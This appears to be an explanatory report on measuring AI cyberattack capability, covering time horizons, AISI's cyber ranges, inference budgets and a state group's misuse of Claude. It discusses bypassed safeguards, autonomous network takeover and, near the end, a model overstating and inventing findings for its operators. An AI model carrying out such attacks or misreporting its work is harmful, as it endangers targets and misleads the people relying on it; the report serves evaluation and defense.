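| They need only one success | They design the networks where the conflict takes place |
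| They choose whom to attack | They can limit the damage and recover |
| They choose when to attack | They can monitor their own networks |
| They choose what to aim for | They can supply as much computing power as they can afford |
| Their targets are easy to find | Attackers have to get past every layer of defense |
| Defenders must keep systems running | There are more defenders than attackers |
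| Defenders face more bureaucracy | Attacks take time |
| Many systems share the same weakness | Attacks risk retaliation and escalation |
| Many systems depend on a few key components | Attacks are mostly illegal |

Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many sides for one answer about whom AI will help, and doesn't try to weigh these arguments against each other. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) is less cautious. It starts from the saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and argues that AI agents often add to this advantage.

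Several of the defenders' advantages make failure worse for the attacker. Monitoring makes a failed attempt more likely to reveal something. Because the many defenders share what they find, a failure against one target can spoil later attempts against others. So even an attacker with thousands of weak targets can't assume that every failure will be harmless to them. Lohn notes that AI could increase the number of attempts but would also give defenders more chances to discover who is behind them.

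The need for reliability, on the other hand, slows defenders down. They hesitate to install a security update that might crash their systems, and the flaw it would fix stays open in the meantime. AI could help by testing updates faster, and Lohn thinks anything that made defenders more confident in new fixes would have an unusually large effect.

An attacker that needs only one success can sometimes beat a much stronger defender, depending on how their abilities overlap. Lohn imagines a defending AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and an attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If the two search more or less at random, the attacker has a good chance of finding a weakness that the defender missed. Even if each of the thousand has a 99.9% chance of already being fixed, there is a 63% chance that at least one is not. But if the defender finds everything that the attacker can find,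 the attacker has nothing to exploit, however often it tries. Real cases probably lie between these two extremes. The difference matters most for small organizations, which may soon have good defensive AI but will still face many attackers.

According to the table, attackers need only one success, but they also have to get past every layer of defense. These claims are consistent because the first applies to whole campaigns and the second to the steps within one. An attacker can fail in 99 campaigns and profit from the hundredth, but every necessary step in that campaign has to work.

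## Long chains of steps and how errors add up

When every step of a task has to work, the chance of finishing is the product of the steps' success rates. For n steps that each succeed with probability s, independently of one another:

chance of finishing = s^n

The pass^k calculation also applies to the steps within a single task. A model that gets 90% of single steps right finishes a chain of 32 such steps only 3.4% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and to finish half the time it needs about 97.9%. This fits an observation about early AI agents in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that they often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps required.

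### What breaks the simple product

Recovery makes the biggest difference. If the model detects every failure and can retry the failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step fails only 1% of the time and the model finishes all 32 steps about 72% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, it finishes only 16% of the time. A retry also helps less if the first try failed because the step was too hard. If the model detects every failure but only half of its retries work, it finishes 19% of the time.

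Retrying a failed step takes much less work than restarting the whole chain. If a chain has 32 steps and each try at a step succeeds 90% of the time, an attacker who must restart after every failure needs an average of about 281 tries at single steps to finish once. If the attacker can keep retrying the failed step instead, the average falls to about 36. A test that starts each run from scratch can therefore overstate the average number of tries per success for an attacker who can save progress.

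Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that failures are independent. A model that gets every step right in 90% of its runs and every step wrong in the rest has a 90% success rate on each step and a 90% chance of finishing. Some steps may be unnecessary, too. If failures are independent and a model can skip eight of the 32 steps, its chance of finishing rises from 3.4% to 8%.

A step that the model can never do has the opposite effect. If the model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and always fails the last one, its average success rate per step is 96%, but it will never finish the task. Help from a person who can always do the last step would raise the chance of finishing to 73%. A test of the model alone would give a score of zero whether or not such a person was available.

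### Why the hardest step matters most

A chain can't succeed more often than its hardest step. In a 32-step chain where one step succeeds 10% of the time and the others succeed 99% of the time, the chance of finishing is 7.3%. Making one of the easy steps perfect raises this to 7.4%, while improving the hard step from 10% to 20% raises it to 14.6%.

Long chains of steps also limit the number of attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that even a simple fraud involves several jobs, from choosing victims to laundering the money. Some of these are already cheap, so automating them adds little. If an operation takes ten hours of skilled work and AI removes two, the same staff can run 25% more operations, but the attacker still needs the staff. Automating an expensive job helps more, until another job becomes the bottleneck.

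Which step is the bottleneck depends on the threat actor. One expert on the institute's panel said that spies and state attackers generally lack information about their targets, not technical ability. A novice may lack the technical ability, so a model that is good at a step experts find easy can still matter a great deal. (In biology, the missing step may be practical laboratory work.)

The Golden Gate Institute expects a large effect once AI can do all the bottleneck steps in an attack. Progress could therefore look harmless for a long time. If a novice is stuck on five steps, a model that solves four of them still leaves the novice unable to finish the task, and a modest improvement on the fifth could then make finishing possible.

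### How time horizons work

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experts to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, then runs each AI agent six times on every task. It fits a curve for each agent:

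chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

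GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 25 minutes. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires a much shorter task. The curve is symmetrical in multiples of task length, so GPT-5's 20% horizon would be about five and a half times its 50% horizon, or 12.5 hours.

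For misuse, the 80% horizon is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets one chance, or a novice who couldn't tell that something had gone wrong. The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate and useful for tracking progress. For an attacker who can discard failures, the relevant measure is the 20% horizon or an even lower one, but these rarely get attention. However, METR (2026) warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately. As a result, a model's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks.

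A time horizon doesn't by itself measure what repeated attempts would achieve. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who kept retrying could expect to complete about two-thirds of these tasks, or more if some of the tasks it always failed are very hard for it rather than impossible.

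### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance, with h as the half-life:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

If a task is a long chain of small steps and any step can end the attempt, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR's data roughly fit this pattern, which Ord took as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

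People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, apparently by mistake, since 12 hours is eight half-lives.) People may have been better at fixing their own errors, but Ord noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce a similar pattern.

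Hamilton (2026) then tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, on METR's data. It can be written with one extra number, k:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. The leading models mostly had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

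The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. On tasks ten times as long as that horizon, a constant failure rate gives a success rate of about 0.1%, while a k of 0.6 gives about 6%. That difference would matter much more to an attacker who tolerates failure than to an office. The change is bad for honest users, because with a k of 0.6 the 99% horizon shrinks from about a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth.

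Hamilton's explanation is that people recover from errors better than models do. That may be true, but the data compare different tasks of different lengths and don't record when each attempt went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also push k below 1, even if agents never recovered from errors, and the GPT-5 results suggest that the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

It is also unclear which curve to trust. Hamilton's fitted METR's data better for seven models, and METR's type of curve fitted better for another seven. The two agree at middling success rates, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

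### Horizons in 2026

METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

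The figures also depend on how analysts treat the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

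Time horizons can double at a steady rate even when ability improves unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

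Horizons in ordinary work may be far shorter than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what the same models would score on METR's scale. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test with automatic scoring, which is a good reason to doubt that benchmark horizons carry over to real attacks. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. If more than a fifth of short requests are impossible, no model can reach 80%. A horizon measured at a lower success rate would be less sensitive to them and closer to what a patient attacker needs.

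### How fast the cyber horizon doubles

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same approach to computer security, using self-contained tasks that take experts up to 12 hours. It reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon under these conditions was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't yet say whether this was an exception or the start of a faster trend.

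The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a separate study of offensive security tasks by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

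The latest horizon lengths are much less certain than the direction of the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

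An 80% horizon measured with a small inference budget underestimates what a model could do for an attacker with more money and many attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its cyber ranges (simulated networks) and thinks more would have helped. But the tasks behind the horizon cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI says the results don't show how models would do against defended systems.

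### Steps completed and attempts completed

For one cyber range with 32 steps, AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. The same improvement in a model can change these two measures by very different amounts. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and stops at its first failure would complete 8.7 steps on average and finish 3.4% of its attempts. At 95% per step, the average would rise to 15.3, less than double, while the share of attempts that finish would rise almost sixfold.

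Two models with the same average can also pose quite different risks. One might always complete 16 steps and then get stuck, while the other finishes half of its attempts and fails at the first step in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only the second could carry out the whole attack.

The share of attempts completed is the relevant measure for a novice working alone, because they can't take over where the model stops. It is also the relevant measure for criminals who run the model against thousands of weak targets, though a much smaller share is enough for them. For a covert operator, the relevant measure is the chance of finishing on the first attempt.

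The average number of steps completed is more relevant to a skilled team, which can save labor on the steps the model completes and do the others itself. How much labor it saves also depends on which steps those are, since 16 easy ones may save very little. Some attackers don't need the last step. If the information they want is halfway through the network, an attempt that stops there has succeeded for them, even though the test counts it as a failure.

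## Cyber tests and what their success rates show

Most cyber tests of AI fall into three types. Isolated challenges test one skill at a time. In other tests, the model has to find or exploit flaws in software. In cyber ranges, such as AISI's 32-step network, it has to carry out a whole attack. A success rate of 50% means something different in each type, because testers give the model different amounts of help and count different things as success.

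### What counts as a success

In an isolated challenge, testers hide a string of text in a small practice system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the string. AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest typically require at least ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because testers have hidden a string, the model knows that a solution exists, which a real attacker doesn't know in advance.

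Tests on real software remove that hint. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The testers choose an objective they can verify but plant no flaw, so the model may have to discover one that nobody knew about. GPT-6 Astra met the objective in 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Failures are hard to interpret because some targets may have no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed.

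Irregular groups these challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions only partly matched the models' success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded slightly more often on the Hard challenges (17%) than on the Easy ones (14%). GPT-6 Astra did best on Easy (63%), but better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, Elite. A model may therefore succeed at a task experts consider hard even if it has failed at one they consider easy.

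In some tests, the model starts with a known flaw and only has to find a working way to exploit it. Success shows that it can do a smaller part of an attack, but this matters for any organization that is slow to install updates.

Cyber ranges are the most demanding type of cyber test. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

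A model that scores well on single tasks may still score badly on a cyber range. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a plan with branches, or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing single tasks underestimates the operational risk. This weakness seems to imply the opposite, because a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on the separate skills suggest.

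Success rates also depend on how much information a model is given at the start. *RangeFactory* (2026) built 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains and tested four models with different amounts of information. Adding a network map to the starting address and objective made only a modest difference. All four models did much better when they were also given the services to target, those services' known flaws and the necessary credentials, but even then the best model failed on nearly half of the ranges. Finding the right target was a large part of the models' difficulty, but so was carrying out a long attack once they had that target.

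### AISI's ranges in 2026

At the start of April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had come closest, completing 16 steps on average. By December, two models were finishing a much harder range every time.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
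| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, only six more than Opus 4.6. The three finished attempts matter more than the average to a novice working alone.

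Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed this range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack such equipment. The newer version then finished the range in three of ten attempts. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release.

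Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of about 45% on The Last Ones, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement is more convincing together with the Cooling Tower result than on its own.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the simulated network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a machine but no login credentials, and had to take administrative control of the research systems without human help.

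Of the two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which cost about $50. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and some news coverage compared those five months with the model's five hours. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

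How the models succeeded may matter more than their score. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges, and experts had thought models were worst at this kind of work. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* judged that models were good at individual moves but weak at strategy, and that long chains of steps were an effective barrier. Irregular also warned against treating these limits as stable, and AISI's results support that warning.

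### Why the scores may be too low

Testers record a failure when a model runs out of its inference budget, even if it would have succeeded with a larger one. AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tests with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

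AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a safety policy set its threshold at 20%, the model would fall below it with the smaller token budget and above it with the larger one. If the success rate rises logarithmically with tokens, each doubling of the budget in this example adds a little over five points, so the next five points would take about another 50 million tokens per attempt.

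A larger token budget can raise the success rate and still increase the number of tokens used per success. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the expected number of tokens per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. It starts high because almost no runs succeed with a tiny budget, and it rises again because much of a huge budget goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. In AISI's example, if every run used its whole budget, one success would take 40 million tokens on average with the small budget and about 167 million with the large one. Many short runs would then use fewer tokens per success than a few long ones, but only on tasks that a short run can sometimes solve. For the 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens, AISI's results give no evidence that short runs would ever succeed.

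A later AISI paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested a larger set of ten models on 71 isolated challenges, with five attempts at each challenge. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, though the bar for this was low, at one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models could solve more of the challenges and solved them more consistently, with the largest gains on the hardest ones. McFadyen and colleagues therefore think that tests with a fixed budget may understate the abilities of each new generation of models by more than the last.

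A larger budget doesn't always help much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points on average. On The Last Ones, the scores of two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer version of Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

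At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The expense adds up over many tasks and repeats. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,500 per model, and comparing several models and settings would multiply that cost. This gives testers a practical reason to set small token budgets, which doesn't apply to an attacker interested in one target.

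A new model can solve tasks that an older one rarely solves, even with repeated attempts. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so there was evidently a large group of tasks that it could rarely or never do. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

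Testers usually start every attempt from scratch, but attackers may not have to. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on progress another model had made against the same system, which saved time and money. Attackers can also improve an agent after a model's release, so a pre-release score may understate what the model later makes possible.

For these reasons, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy doesn't prove that it can't succeed. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI also describes the two Astra models' results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

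### Why the same scores may be too high

The biggest omission from AISI's ranges is people trying to stop the attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI said in April that it couldn't tell from this range whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy partly addresses that question. It has automated protection on its machines, along with other standard defenses, but no security team to watch the alerts and respond. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, stay inside a network after someone noticed them, or do real damage there.

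The models' speed would matter much more if a security team were defending the target. Suppose defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intrusion and ending it. An attack that took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours would then succeed about 20% of the time, and one that took GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours only about 1% of the time, even though both models score 100% without defenders. The 10% is only an illustration, and the real chance would vary from hour to hour, since some of the work may be invisible to the target.

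Some evidence also suggests that models have improved less at avoiding defenses than at other parts of an attack. In Irregular's isolated tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the evasion category, the newer model scored 52% and the older one 51%. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so the result from one category isn't conclusive, but tests on a range without defenders would barely measure this weakness.

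Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no credentials, but they effectively began with a foothold in the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 are therefore good evidence about what it can do once inside, but weaker evidence about whether it can get in. It also helped the models that the machines were missing recent security updates and that AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, which didn't work well in the simulation.

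A more basic limitation of earlier ranges was that AISI had planted a route for the model to find. This guaranteed that a complete attack was possible, but a real network may not allow one. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber have no planted route, so success on them is stronger evidence about real targets.

The effect of the ranges' small size is harder to judge. In *RangeFactory*'s tests, placing the same attack in a larger network lowered the models' success rates by about ten percentage points, which suggests that results from small networks are too high. But a larger network also offers more ways in. Zero Energy lacks the cloud services that most organizations now rely on, the old, half-forgotten equipment that many companies keep, and real users who might make mistakes. A typical company's network might therefore be harder to navigate than Zero Energy's but easier to break into.

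AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would face refusals and monitoring, and OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards before launch. The score therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could do today, but it's the right figure for an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model. It may also be an early sign of what models without effective safeguards will be able to do. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, though AISI warns that open models may not match the more recent jumps in ability as quickly.

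A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost an estimated $46 and $1.19 respectively. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than any of the others, so its low price per run doesn't imply a low price per success.

Skills from the ranges carry over to at least some real systems. AISI describes how a model used less than £150 in tokens to find a way to exploit a misconfiguration in a real system with many users. Nobody had planted the route, which chained five steps and would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only one case, and the model found the route for the system's defenders, which doesn't show that it could have used the route unnoticed.

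Evidence about the best-protected targets is mixed. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reports that, in expert-led assessments, the same model could attack hardened browsers and operating systems through previously unknown flaws. The model also solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time. These findings may all be correct, because "hardened" can describe anything from a carefully configured office network to a product that specialists have spent years securing.

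### When every attempt succeeds

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own hard challenges, the success rate rose from almost zero to about 60% in the second half of 2025. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that by late 2025 a security executive's team considered the public cyber tests "totally saturated" and "useless". The executive's firm uses AI agents to test companies' defenses, so it benefits from saying that its agents have beaten every benchmark, but the published scores also suggest that the tests are becoming saturated.

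A high score on an old test may also reflect memorization, because public challenges and their solutions end up in training data. OpenAI addressed this in ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, by making a new version with flaws from the previous three months.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

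Both models scored lower on the new version, which suggests that familiarity with the older flaws had raised their original scores, although the newer flaws may just be harder to exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the original test and about seven times as high on the new version, so anyone who looked only at the original would have underestimated the change from one model to the next.

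Testing models on new flaws prevents them from relying on remembered solutions, but they can still outgrow the tests quickly. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. RAND recommends that testers move beyond isolated challenges and passive, vulnerable networks to environments with active defenders. In April, AISI had announced plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to incidents, but Zero Energy covers only the automated part of that plan.

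GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in 12 runs doesn't establish exactly how reliable it is. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra might fail as often as one time in five. AISI would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. That precision matters mainly for an attacker who expects only one chance.

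Testers can also lower the token budget until the model starts to fail. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a range of budgets, because results at high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve and results at low budgets indicate what people with little money could. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. The share of runs that would succeed within 20 million tokens is probably well below 100%, so a test with that budget could still measure how much the next model improves.

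Changing the starting conditions would let testers measure separately the skills that Zero Energy currently tests together. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. A model that always succeeds from the inside but only occasionally from the outside would be most useful to attackers who already have another way in. With defenders present, testers could also record how many alarms the model sets off before it reaches the goal, and whether it can continue after a defender has shut it out of one machine.

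All the Zero Energy runs were fully autonomous, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Guidance from a person might get a weaker model such as GPT-5.6 Sol past the point where it fails alone. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which already succeeds every time, guidance could only make the attack faster, cheaper or harder to detect.

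## Real cyberattacks and how much AI adds to them

By December 2026, two AI models could take over AISI's hardest practice network every time. How much harm this ability does outside the tests also depends on how many people use it and how often. As a rough formula:

victims = attackers × targets per attacker × success rate per target

Cyber tests mostly measure the success rate. But if AI lets the same criminals try ten times as many targets, they could find up to ten times as many victims, even if each target is as hard to break into as before. AI can also increase the number of attackers by making attacks possible for people who couldn't have carried them out without help.

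### Why incident counts can't show uplift

To measure uplift, researchers need to know what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. In a trial, they can estimate this from a control group, but they can't randomly assign real criminals to work with or without a model. Comparing criminals who chose to use AI with those who didn't is unreliable, because the first group may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with.

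Counts of cyberattacks also depend on how many victims report them. If 1,000 organizations are breached every year, and 10% report it one year and 20% the next, the number of reports doubles even though the number of breaches hasn't changed. Successful attackers also hide, so if AI helps them stay unnoticed, the attacks it helped most may be missing from the count.

Counting only "AI-enabled" attacks creates another problem, because criminals also use AI for routine work. Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, studied someone who secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. This person used AI to look after servers and write code, but the recovered conversations don't link AI to the mining software, so it is unclear whether this was an AI-enabled attack. If every criminal used a chatbot for odd jobs, every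 attack might count as one, even if AI had added no victims.

A flat count is also hard to interpret. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a jump in phishing (fraud by deceptive messages) after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in 2023. A nonprofit that tracks phishing recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop that it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allowed that criminals might just be slow to adopt AI. Their figures also come from long before models could carry out attacks themselves.

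### A spying campaign that could afford failures

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude to break into networks. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of breaches. If a handful means four to six, the group got into about 13% to 20% of its targets.

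This group attacked many targets at once, so it could tolerate failures that a spy inside one guarded network could not. The percentage can't be compared with a test score, because the model may have made many attempts at each organization and Anthropic may not have found every breach.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The people running it therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

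Anthropic gives no estimate of the delay this caused. In its two detailed examples, the model worked for one to six hours, and a person then spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If those examples are typical, checking took up a small part of the campaign. Some false claims are also easy to catch. A person can check a stolen password by trying to log in, but needs more knowledge to judge whether a stolen document is valuable.

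The group probably benefited mainly by saving labor. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. If people would otherwise have done all of it, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. It is unknown whether the success rate per target also rose. A well-funded state group would presumably have breached some of these organizations without AI, but nobody can say how many.

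Relying on a company's model also exposed the group to the risk that the company would cut it off. The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts as it found them. The supplier of a model can interrupt all of a group's intrusions, while a security team at one target can stop only the intrusion it faces. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't face the risk of being cut off by a supplier.

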